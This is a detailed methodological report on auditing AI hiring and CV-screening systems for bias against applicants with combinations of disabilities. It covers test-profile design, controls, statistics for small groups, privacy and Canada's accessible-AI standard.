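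A covering array is a list that covers combinations of conditions with relatively few test cases. In a pairwise array for yes-or-no conditions, for any two conditions, the list includes candidates with both, only the first, only the second, and neither.

Six profiles are enough to cover every pair of ten conditions in all four combinations (both, neither, and each without the other). *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022), part of the manual for a mathematics program, describes the construction. Profile 1 has no condition. Each condition goes to a different set of three of the other five profiles, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two of these sets share at least one profile, which has both conditions. Because the sets differ, each condition also appears in a profile without the other.

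| Profile | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Blindness, deafness, autism, ADHD, depression, anxiety |
| 3 | Blindness, deafness, autism, dyslexia, back pain, epilepsy |
| 4 | Blindness, ADHD, depression, dyslexia, back pain, cerebral palsy |
| 5 | Deafness, ADHD, anxiety, dyslexia, epilepsy, cerebral palsy |
| 6 | Autism, depression, anxiety, back pain, epilepsy, cerebral palsy |

An eleventh condition would require a seventh profile. Covering every combination of three conditions takes more profiles, but not many more. Colbourn gives a 13-row array that includes every three-way combination of ten yes-or-no factors.

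The table also shows why this is a poor way to invent applicants. Few real people resemble profile 2. If a hiring system gave that profile a low score, the auditor would not know which of its 15 pairs of conditions was responsible, or whether the system had reacted to seeing six diagnoses on one CV. She also could not calculate an interaction, because no profile has only one condition.

Limiting the number of conditions per profile removes most of the array's saving. With a limit of three, each profile can pair a condition with at most two of the other nine, so each condition must appear in at least five profiles. Ten conditions then need at least 50 appearances, which takes at least 17 profiles at three per profile. With a limit of two, the array saves nothing, because the auditor needs a separate profile for each of the 45 pairs.

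Covering arrays are more useful for the other features of a profile, such as the job, the severity of a condition and the place where the applicant discloses it, because an auditor can combine these freely without creating an unlikely person. NIST offers free software that builds the arrays.

*A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models* (Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2022) used pairwise arrays to test the fairness of models that predicted income, credit risk and reoffending. The tests needed between 64 and 676 cases per dataset. Each test changed only the person's sex, race or age and checked whether the prediction changed. It did in 2% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of model. In two of the three datasets, no single case produced a changed prediction in all four types of model, so one system may fail a set of cases that another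 passes.

In *Coverage Guided Fairness Testing*, Morales, Kitamura and Takada (2021) likewise found more unfair decisions with a combinatorial set of test cases than earlier work had found with random ones. Neither team tested disability.

To keep their cases realistic, Patel and colleagues had a program find patterns in the training data and excluded cases that broke them. In their example of university admissions, every Californian in the data had scored 70 or more, so the program never produced a Californian with a lower score. This would be risky in a disability audit. If past records contain no applicant who is both deaf and blind, the program may find a pattern that deaf people are never blind and exclude the profile the auditor needs. The auditor should write the exclusion rules herself and rule out only cases that cannot occur.

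*Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models using Combinatorial Testing in Latent Space* (Dahal, Shree and colleagues, 2025) instead builds combinations inside a generative model, which turns each one into a complete record. These records may look more natural, but such a model learns little about people who are rare in its training data. *GenFair* (2025), which presents another test generator, warns that its tests may not properly expose rare combinations for this reason.

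### Sampling by how common a combination is

An auditor can instead draw profiles at random, with each combination of disabilities as common as it is among real disabled applicants. If 18% of disabled applicants had both a mental health condition and a back or limb problem, about 18% of the profiles would too. The average result then estimates how the system treats disabled applicants as a whole, and the auditor can easily state the test's coverage.

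A random sample of disabled applicants misses most rare combinations of disabilities. If one disabled applicant in 500 is deaf and blind, a random sample of 175 profiles has only a 30% chance of including anyone who is both.

Good data are also hard to find, because published survey tables rarely show pairs of conditions. A researcher with the individual records from the survey Ne'eman used could count combinations of two or three conditions, but would still have to adjust the counts to reflect disabled job applicants rather than disabled people in general.

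When tests are cheap, it is better to test every combination equally often and weight the results afterwards:

overall pass rate = sum of (combination's share of applicants × its pass rate)

If every combination of disabilities gets the same number of test cases, the estimate for deaf-blind applicants is as precise as the one for applicants with depression and a bad back. The overall result can then be weighted using survey data on how common each combination is. If a better survey appears, anyone can recalculate that result without running the tests again. For expensive tests with human volunteers, it makes more sense to sample combinations in proportion to how common they are.

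Without such weights, the share of test cases that fail does not estimate how many people a system harms. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* about their own 479,066 test items, which add identities to existing questions about bias. They describe the set as a check on how sensitive models are, not as representative of the population.

### Looking for combinations likely to fail

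Auditors can also deliberately include rare combinations that they expect to cause problems. For interviews and games, the obvious choices are conditions whose accommodations conflict, such as deafness with blindness, or dyslexia with back pain when the only accommodation is a longer test. These conflicts matter less in CV screening, where applicants don't need captions or a chair. The greater concern there is that two conditions together may suggest that an applicant needs a lot of support.

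Testing combinations that the auditor suspects will fail is the easiest way to find a serious failure, but it finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of. It also gives little evidence of how common failures are. If 12 of 20 suspicious combinations fail, it doesn't follow that 60% of all combinations would. The auditor should write down her list and her reasons before she sees any results, or she may be tempted to add combinations that happened to fail.

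The most direct comparison of selection methods comes from outside hiring. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. It used 40 separate changes to the pictures (such as blurring) or the questions (such as typing errors), and 400 combinations of a picture change with a question change. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, failed at least one combination on 26% to 29% of the questions where they had passed every separate change.

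Because Wan and Wang had run all 400 combinations, they could work out how many of these vulnerable questions each method would have found with only 25 tests per question.

| Order of testing | Vulnerable questions found (Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| Combinations on which other models had failed most | 80% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53–57% |
| Random | 43–44% |

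Covering arrays did better than chance but worse than simple guesses about where failures were likely. The percentages won't apply to hiring, since disabilities are not much like blur and typing errors, but the ranking is a good reason to begin with combinations that earlier hiring models handled badly. Auditors can't yet do this for multiple disability, because no published experiment has tested a hiring model on it, so the first audits will have to try every pair. Later audits can be shorter.

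Auditors should also keep the single-condition tests. In *HInter*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) changed one or two identities at a time in sentences they gave to 18 language models. When changing two identities altered a model's answer, changing at least one of them alone also altered it in all but 16.6% of cases. The identities were race, gender and bodily traits, and the models included older ones such as GPT-3.5, so the share could be quite different for two disabilities.

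### How a profile should reveal its conditions

Real applicants rarely list their diagnoses. A believable profile might list a network for deaf professionals under memberships and include a request in the cover letter for documents that work with a screen reader. Two conditions can appear in different parts of the application, as they often would in a real one.

Many applicants with more than one disability would disclose only one. The test set needs a separate profile for them only if the undisclosed condition leaves a trace in the application, such as an employment gap. Since a two-year gap may lower anybody's score, the auditor should also test the gap alone and the disclosed condition alone.

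Severity is best described by its effects at work. An employer learns more from "I follow most meetings with hearing aids" or "I work through a sign-language interpreter" than from "moderate" or "severe". Milder versions of a disability need testing too, because a system that passes with the most severe version may still fail with them. In Wan and Wang's tests, two Qwen models failed below full strength on 11% to 14% of the questions where they had passed every full-strength test. The profile should also make clear that the candidate can do the job, or a lower score might be justified.

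The number of accommodation requests needs to vary separately from the number of conditions. People with two conditions will often make two requests, and a system might react to the apparent cost of the accommodations rather than to the disabilities. One profile can describe an applicant who is deaf and has ADHD and whose only request is for written interview questions, which could help with both. Another can have one condition and two requests.

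### Separating a second condition from a second mention

A CV that reveals two conditions usually contains more text about disability than a CV that reveals one, and language models can react strongly to text that should not matter. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote CVs for 17 occupations without changing the candidates' qualifications. Depending on the model, this changed between 29% and 46% of decisions about which of two candidates was better. For one model, adding redundant summaries changed 25% of decisions, and imitating the errors of a badly converted file changed 47%. All six models were small and open, and the best current models may be less sensitive, but an auditor should measure this sensitivity in the system she is testing.

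One safeguard is to give every CV the same number of short items in the same places and change only the subject of each item. In a test of autism and depression, each CV could have two items, such as a membership and an award. A neutral item might be an award from a music society. The test also needs a CV that mentions one condition twice, so that it has as much disability text as the one that mentions both conditions.

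The table gives invented scores out of 100 for three systems.

| Subjects of the two items | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Autism, neutral | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Depression, neutral | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Autism, autism | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Depression, depression | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Autism, depression | 60 | 62 | 55 |

Each condition alone lowers the score by four points, so adding the two penalties predicts a score of 62 for the CV that mentions both. System A scores this combined CV at 60, but it gives the same score when either condition is mentioned twice. It therefore penalises a second item about disability, whichever condition the item concerns, and an auditor without the two rows of repeated mentions would wrongly report an interaction. System B scores the combined CV at 62, as predicted, because it ignores repetition and the two separate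 penalties add up. Only System C scores the combined CV lower than both the prediction and the CVs that mention one condition twice.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check for race. They inserted "Black", "White" or the irrelevant word "standing" at the same point in test sentences and had five models pick the less biased option. On a scale from 0 to 1, "Black" raised the average accuracy score by 0.10 and "White" raised it by 0.02, while "standing" lowered it by 0.01. Simply adding a word therefore did not explain the change.

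A few other controls are worth adding because they take little extra work. Including a non-disabled candidate who volunteers for a disability charity shows whether the system is reacting to activism. Swapping the order of the two conditions shows whether the one listed first counts for more. Scoring the same CV several times shows how much the results vary by chance.

### Who writes and checks the profiles

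Someone who has never requested an accommodation may not know how people word the request, or which of two conditions they would rather not disclose. For a similar reason, Kim and colleagues had specialists, including disabled people, write most of the *DisaBench* questions by hand. GPT-4o drafted 26 of the 175 questions, and a disability expert reviewed and revised each draft. Disabled contributors to a hiring audit should have similar authority, including the power to reject a profile.

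The auditor should use more than one reviewer. The four *DisaBench* raters largely agreed on which categories of harm were worse, but each gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability. A deaf reviewer and a blind reviewer may therefore both approve a profile that a deaf-blind person would find absurd. When two conditions require conflicting accommodations, the auditor should look for at least one reviewer who has both, and pay them for the work.

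Using a language model to write whole profiles is quick, but the profiles may contain stereotypes. In *ABLEIST*, models produced stereotyped framings in nearly every conversation about a disabled candidate. If a model writes an autistic applicant's CV, it may describe a brilliant programmer with no interest in people, and the audit would then measure how another model reacts to that stereotype.

It is safer to write the career history first and add the disability afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did. They had GPT-4o describe each candidate's past jobs and told it not to use names, pronouns or demographic references.

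Automatic checks can remove the worst errors. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reject implausible combinations, such as a child described as an employee, and experts then approved 93.5% of a sample of what remained. At that rate, about 90 of 1,400 profiles would still be faulty. The experts saw only items the model had accepted, so they could not tell whether it had rejected good ones. A model might reject a deaf-blind accountant as implausible even though such people exist, so disabled reviewers should see the rejected profiles as well.

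### A specification for one modest audit

The following design would suit a language model that scores CVs. The design is about a fifth the size of the full set of 70,000.

| Part of the design | Choice | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Depression, back pain, ADHD, autism, deafness, blindness | |
| Combinations | None (1), each alone (6), every pair (15), four sets of three | 26 |
| Text controls | Each condition mentioned twice (6) and three times (6); charity volunteer without a disability (1); reworded CV without a disability (1) | 14 |
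| Sex and race | Black and white men and women | 4 |
| Base CVs | Five for each of six jobs | 30 |
| Repeated scores | Same CV, same prompt | 3 |
| **Total** | 40 versions × 4 × 30 × 3 | **14,400 scores** |

Every version of a CV has three short items, with neutral items filling any places not used for a condition. The base CVs should be close to the pass mark, where a penalty can show. Of the four sets of three conditions, two could be combinations that are probably common, such as autism, ADHD and depression. The other two could be combinations that reviewers expect to fail, such as deafness, blindness and depression.

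Four other features vary between the base CVs: mild or substantial effects at work, an accommodation request or none, an employment gap or none, and disclosure in the CV or in the cover letter. Five combinations are enough for every pair of options from different features to appear together at least once, so each of a job's five CVs can use a different combination. A CV with an employment gap keeps it in all 40 versions. In versions with no condition, a request of similar length about the interview date replaces the accommodation request. Varying these features shows whether a result holds across different kinds of application, but 30 CVs are too few to measure each feature's effect precisely. A pilot run would show whether 30 are enough for the main comparisons.

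If the employer also uses a recorded interview or a game, the auditor could pay a dozen people with combinations of disabilities from the high-risk list to try it with their usual equipment and describe where they got stuck. She should report those barriers separately and not turn them into a pass rate.

The published report should state:

- which combinations the auditor tested, which she left out and why, and the resulting coverage, both for conditions alone and with sex and race
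- the exact wording of every item, the prompt, the system's version and the dates of the test
- the average score and pass rate for every combination and every control, so that readers can calculate interactions on whichever scale they prefer
- how much scores changed when the auditor repeated a test or reworded a CV
- how many CVs gained and how many lost when she added a second condition
- who wrote and checked the profiles, which conditions they had experience of, and what they rejected
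- which comparisons she had planned before seeing the results

Audits need to report gains and losses separately because the two can cancel out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding "Black" to a question turned 17% of GPT-5-mini's correct answers into wrong ones and 52% of its wrong answers into correct ones. The average improved, so reporting only the average would have hidden the new errors.

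The auditor should publish the wording of the items but keep some of the base CVs private. Otherwise a vendor could train its system on the published cases and pass the next audit without treating real applicants any better.

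## How to measure fairness for very small groups

Employers' records cover only the people who applied, and few applicants share any particular combination of conditions. Statistical methods can make better use of this limited data, but some also hide the groups the auditor is looking for.

### How many applicants an audit needs

Suppose a system selects 20% of applicants in general but only 16% of those who are deaf and have ADHD, an impact ratio of exactly 0.80. By convention, auditors accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the number of people the auditor needs in the group is about

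*n* = (1.96 × √*V*₀ + 0.84 × √*V*₁)² / gap²

*V*₀ measures how much individual results vary if both groups really have the same selection rate, and *V*₁ measures how much they vary if the gap is real. A group with selection rate *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*). The gap is four percentage points, so gap² is 0.0016.

| Comparison | *V*₀ | *V*₁ | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of equal size | 2 × 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.295 | 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.294 | About 1,450 in each group |
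| A small group and a very large one | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160 | 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134 | About 750 in the small group |

The second row needs fewer people because the large group's rate is known almost exactly. But if one applicant in 200 has both conditions, it would take 150,000 applications to find 750 such people. The average position in the pymetrics data drew about 2,400 applications, which would include about 12 people with both conditions.

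If a hiring system rejects all 12 members of a group, that proves little. Even if their true selection rate were 20%, all 12 would be rejected by chance about 7% of the time. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call this a resolution limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. When a system rejects 90% of all applicants, rejecting every member of a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members. When it rejects half of all applicants, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough.

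If at least 30 people passed and at least 30 failed, both inside and outside the group, the test uses the usual bell-curve approximation. For smaller counts, it starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely, simulates many rates that fit the observed counts, and reports the range that contains 95% of the gaps between the group's rate and everyone else's. For the 12 rejected applicants, the plausible selection rates run from almost zero to 25%, so the auditor cannot rule out equal treatment.

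*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds on this test and counts a disparity only where it exceeds sampling noise. That prevents false alarms, but the 12 rejected applicants would score zero, the same as a group the system treats perfectly. An auditor who uses such a measure should label groups this small "too small to judge" instead of reporting a zero.

### Why interactions need even more data

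Suppose an auditor has four equal groups of applicants: those with neither of two conditions, those with only the first, those with only the second, and those with both. To estimate the average effect of one condition, she compares the two groups that have it with the two that don't. To estimate the interaction, she has to compare the averages of all four groups, and each of these is less certain because it is based on half as many applicants.

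Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, shows that an interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. Because a standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large.

In the example above, detecting an average effect of four points took about 2,900 people in total. Detecting an interaction of four points would therefore take about 11,600, and one of two points about 46,400. The increase is smaller if she measures the effect of deafness only among people without the other condition, as the logistic model described earlier does. That estimate is less certain than the average, so detecting an interaction half as large as the effect takes 8 times the sample needed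 to detect the effect, instead of 16 times.

Real groups are rarely equal in size, and the size of the group with both conditions usually limits what an audit can detect. Even if the auditor knew the other three groups' rates exactly, she would need about 3,000 people with both conditions to detect a drop from a predicted 20% to 18%. If they make up 0.5% of applicants, she would need about 600,000 applications.

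Many auditors will look for interactions anyway, but they can miss real ones and overestimate those they detect. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When the study does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach statistical significance. An auditor could therefore miss a real two-point interaction nine times out of ten, and report it as about seven points when they do detect it. Gelman advises reporting interactions with their uncertainty and no longer expecting them to be significant.

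The multiple of 16 assumes a fairly mild interaction. In the video interview described earlier, captions might work well for most deaf applicants and fail only those who also have low vision. An interaction that strong is as easy to detect as the average effect of deafness, given the same total sample in equal groups. A complete barrier takes even fewer people to detect. If half of all applicants pass, the probability that six deaf applicants with low vision would all fail by chance is under 2%.

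### Testing many combinations at once

Ne'eman's 36 diagnostic categories form 630 pairs. If an auditor tests every pair at the 5% level and the system treats them all fairly, about 30 will still appear to be treated unfairly. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The table shows how this correction raises the sample size needed to detect the gap between 20% and 16%, if each pair makes up 0.5% of applicants.

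| Pairs tested | Level for each test | People with each pair | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 750 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1,280 | 256,000 |
| 630 | 0.008% | 2,230 | 446,000 |

A short list of combinations, fixed in advance, therefore saves a lot of data.

The correction that Bommasani and colleagues used is less strict because it allows a small share of false alarms. In its usual version, the auditor ranks the results from least to most likely to be chance. With 630 pairs, the limit is 5% ÷ 630 for the top result, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on. She finds the lowest-ranked result that meets its limit and reports it along with everything ranked above it. This suits a first screening, since a false alarm leads only to a follow-up test.

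### Shrinkage, and the group it can hide

A hierarchical model estimates all the groups together and assumes that their true rates are spread around a common average. It then moves each group's observed rate toward that average, and it moves small groups furthest because luck affects them most. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The estimate is

estimate = *w* × (group's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (average rate), with *w* = *n* / (*n* + λ).

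The weight *w* approaches 1 as the group size *n* grows. The parameter λ is the variance between individuals divided by the variance between groups. *MESD* (2026), a measure of whether explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable across groups, uses the same weight.

Suppose 40% of non-disabled applicants pass a recorded interview, and the average pass rate across many combinations of conditions is also 40%. Individual results then have a variance of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. If the groups' true pass rates typically differ from the average by five percentage points, the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, and λ is 0.24 ÷ 0.0025 = 96.

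| Combination | Passed | Own rate | Weight *w* | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression and back pain | 152 of 400 | 38% | 0.81 | 38.4% |
| Autism and ADHD | 30 of 60 | 50% | 0.38 | 43.8% |
| Dyslexia and epilepsy | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.09 | 42.8% |
| Deafness and low vision | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.09 | 36.2% |

Shrinkage works well for the third row. Seven passes out of ten is weak evidence that people with dyslexia and epilepsy do unusually well, and 42.8% is a more sensible guess than 70%.

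In the last row, the model's estimate hides a serious problem. None of the ten applicants passed, but the estimated rate of 36.2% gives an impact ratio of 0.91, well above four-fifths. Under the model, a true rate of zero is practically impossible because it would be eight times as far from the average as is typical, so the ten failures count as bad luck. If they happened because the captions disappear when an applicant enlarges the screen, the model's assumption is wrong for this group.

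A simple test would have flagged this result, since ten people with a true pass rate of 40% would all fail only 0.6% of the time. But if all 630 pairs had ten members each, about four would show such a result by chance. The auditor should therefore publish the raw counts beside the shrunken estimates and follow up extreme results by asking people what went wrong.

### MAIHDA and structured regression

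Health researchers often use a hierarchical model called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people, divided into 384 groups by sex, race, education, income and age.

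The first model included only the groups and found that 9.4% of the variation in readings was between them. The second model added the separate effects of sex, race and the other characteristics, so any difference that remained for a group was its interaction effect. The share of variation between groups fell to 0.9%, which means the separate effects accounted for about 91% of the variance between groups. The second model needed 13 coefficients, plus one number for the spread of the interactions, while an ordinary regression with every interaction would have needed 384 coefficients.

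The second model also shrinks estimates more sensibly, moving a small group's estimated pass rate toward the rate its separate characteristics predict rather than toward the overall average. This would help an auditor when each of two conditions lowers the pass rate on its own. It would not help with the deaf applicants with low vision if captions are enough for applicants who are only deaf and spoken questions are enough for those who only have low vision, because the separate effects would then predict a normal pass rate.

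Evans and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. They recommend examining the groups one by one, because the overall percentages barely change if 383 groups follow the additive pattern and one does not. Shrinkage may also hide a real interaction in a group that is too small. But it partly eases the problem of many comparisons, because it makes extreme results less extreme before anyone reports them.

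Despite these faults, MAIHDA may be the best method for sparse data. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, a simulation study with 192 groups, found that few methods worked well with small samples for yes-or-no outcomes. Ignoring interactions gave better estimates than most of the alternatives, but not better than MAIHDA.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) presents a more flexible method for auditing AI. Its example is a program that picks hospital patients with diabetes for extra care. Of 5,000 patients in the test data, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80.

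Their method starts from each group's raw rate and describes the group by its separate characteristics, a marker for its exact combination of them, and other relevant facts such as the number of earlier hospital visits. A regression predicts the rates from these features, with a penalty for each feature it relies on. The method returns the raw rates if there is no penalty and gives every group the same average if the penalty is very large. The researchers choose the penalty that best predicts data they held back.

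The estimates were much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, though two older shrinkage methods did about as well. The gain in certainty was smaller, with confidence intervals at most 20% narrower. That is roughly the effect of having 50% more people, such as nine patients instead of six.

In a disability audit, the auditor could add a feature to the model for pairs of conditions whose accommodations conflict, so that it compares deaf applicants with low vision to others at similar risk. If several of these groups did badly, the results for each would strengthen the evidence for the others instead of being lost in the overall average.

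Herlihy and colleagues also examined five speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of 105 people. When they treated every recording as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, the separate effects of race and gender explained the results, and the evidence for an interaction disappeared. An auditor of a hiring system could easily make the same mistake by scoring 30 invented CVs a hundred times each and treating the 3,000 scores as independent.

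### Pooling across employers

By pooling records, an auditor gets a larger sample without assuming anything about how groups resemble one another. To avoid hiding differences between jobs, she can compare applicants within each job and then combine the results.

Suppose employers use the same tool to fill 50 positions, and each position has a 20% selection rate and 12 applicants with both deafness and ADHD. If these applicants were treated equally, employers would select an average of 2.4 per position, or 120 of the 600 overall. If they select only 96, the shortfall is 24. Chance typically moves such a total by about 10, so a shortfall this large is unlikely to be luck, although no single position could have shown it. If selection rates differed between positions, the auditor would calculate each position's expected number from its own rate.

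The method finds a disadvantage that most positions share. If the group does better than other applicants in 25 positions and worse in another 25, the differences cancel out. Employers would also have to record applicants' conditions in the same way, and few record them at all.

### When a combination identifies a person

If a published table includes only one deaf-blind applicant, blanking out her row may not protect her. Suppose an audit reports that 21 of 60 disabled applicants passed, including 17 of 45 with one condition and 4 of 14 with depression and back pain, and the only other row is blank. A reader can subtract to find that the blank row represents one person, whom the employer rejected.

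The auditor could blank out a second row or merge small groups, but a merged row no longer shows how the system treats deaf-blind people. She could also add a small random number to every count, but this distorts the rates most for the smallest groups, whose data are already the weakest. Changing a count by two shifts the rate of a 400-person group by half a percentage point and that of a ten-person group by 20 points.

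Applicants have reason to care about who sees their disability data. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) describes reports that ACT, an American testing organisation, had passed students' disability information to colleges and sold it, which led to a lawsuit. A reasonable compromise is to give exact figures for small groups only to an independent auditor or regulator, and to publish the barriers those figures reveal instead of the counts. For example, a notice that the captions fail under magnification does not identify any applicant.

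### The objection to group statistics

Some researchers doubt that better estimates would solve the problem. Trewin, who worked on accessibility at IBM, argues that disability is too varied to treat as a variable with a few values. Conditions differ in kind and severity, change over time and occur together, so many disabled people are outliers who resemble neither the majority nor one another.

Trewin imagines 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, competing for 20 interviews. Equal selection rates would give one interview to a disabled applicant. Five of the 50 use a screen reader or magnifier, and an inaccessible online test slows them down so much that the system excludes all five. The employer can still equalize the rates by interviewing one of the other 45 disabled applicants. Separate figures for the five would not reliably reveal the problem, because at a selection rate of 2%, none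 of them would get an interview about 90% of the time even under a fair system.

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Canada, has raised a related concern about systems that work for the average person. She chaired the committee behind Accessibility Standards Canada's *CAN-ASC-6.2:2025 Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), and her centre drafted it, according to the centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. The standard defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average in the data. More representative data cannot remove this harm. If one applicant in 1,000 types with a head pointer, a model trained on a perfectly representative sample can still learn that slow typing predicts poor work, because that prediction will be right for most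 of the other 999.

*What is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett, 2019) warns that fairness methods may benefit disabled people who are otherwise privileged and harm those who are outliers in several ways. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) argues that equality and data protection law apply differently to disability, so disability needs a different approach from other protected characteristics. *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* (Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about hiring.

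The objection is right that a group's average is a poor guide to any one member, but the average can still be meaningful when members differ widely. Evans and colleagues cite a study of single births in which only 2.9% of the variation in birthweight lay between social groups. The predicted averages of the highest and lowest groups still differed by 388 grams, enough to matter medically.

Barriers also vary less than applicants' disabilities do. The puzzle described earlier, offered in pictures or sound, stops everyone who can use neither version, whatever their diagnoses. Grouping applicants by what they need from a test, instead of by diagnosis, would produce fewer and larger groups. This would not help if a model misjudges each outlier in a different way.

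### Individual review and Canada's standard

Trewin considers individual fairness, a criterion that needs no disability labels. It requires a system to treat two applicants alike if they are similarly suited to the job. This similarity is hard to measure. If the measure includes the time taken to finish a test, an applicant with a slow screen reader may appear less suited to the job, and treating that applicant worse would count as fair.

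The Canadian standard relies more on letting people choose a different process. It is voluntary, but organisations that comply may not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without informed consent and an equivalent alternative. An applicant can ask for a process without AI, or for one in which a person supervises the system and verifies the decision. The alternative must be comparable in availability, speed, cost and convenience, and the organisation must keep staff with the expertise to make such decisions fairly. This could solve the problem for someone with a rare combination of conditions without anyone having to estimate a selection rate.

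Organisations must also keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions, reported barriers and unequal treatment. People can contest decisions anonymously, and the organisation must explain how and when it will respond. If a national monitoring system is set up to cover all organisations, they must submit their records to it. This would pool complaints across employers, so a fault that affected one person at each of three companies could be recognised as a pattern.

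The standard still requires separate performance results for disabled people, though it does not specify which conditions or combinations to separate. It also requires anonymisation that prevents re-identification, which may conflict with publishing detailed results for rare combinations. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, it forbids organisations to use a lack of "quantifiable certainty" as a reason for delay. For example, an employer could not wait for 750 deaf-blind applicants before fixing an interview that posed such a threat.

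### Who notices the harm

Individual remedies are also weak because they depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. An applicant with a fair 20% chance of being selected for each job will still be rejected five times in a row about a third of the time, so she cannot tell from five rejections whether a system misread her answers. Derek Mobley says that AI tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, according to IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026), but few people apply for that many jobs and then sue.

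Complaint data have the same problem. Suppose an interview system wrongly rejects ten applicants a year with a particular combination of conditions, and one in 50 of them realises this and complains. The employer would receive one complaint every five years on average. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system is fair, and a large number may only mean that the employer made it easy to complain.

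To choose another route, an applicant also has to know beforehand that the test will not work for her, and asking for an alternative may reveal a disability she would rather keep private. The alternative may not be fairer, given how human employers treated disabled candidates in the field experiments. Finding out whether people who choose human review do better or worse would require group statistics, because their selection rate would have to be compared with that of other applicants.

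Treviranus told OCAD U, the university affiliated with her centre, that clear guidelines can help organisations find barriers "before they impact users". For a very small group, the quickest way to find a barrier is often to reproduce it. If one deaf applicant with low vision reports that the captions vanished, and the auditor sees them vanish again under magnification, the auditor has shown, without needing a sample, that the fault would affect everyone who needs both captions and magnification.
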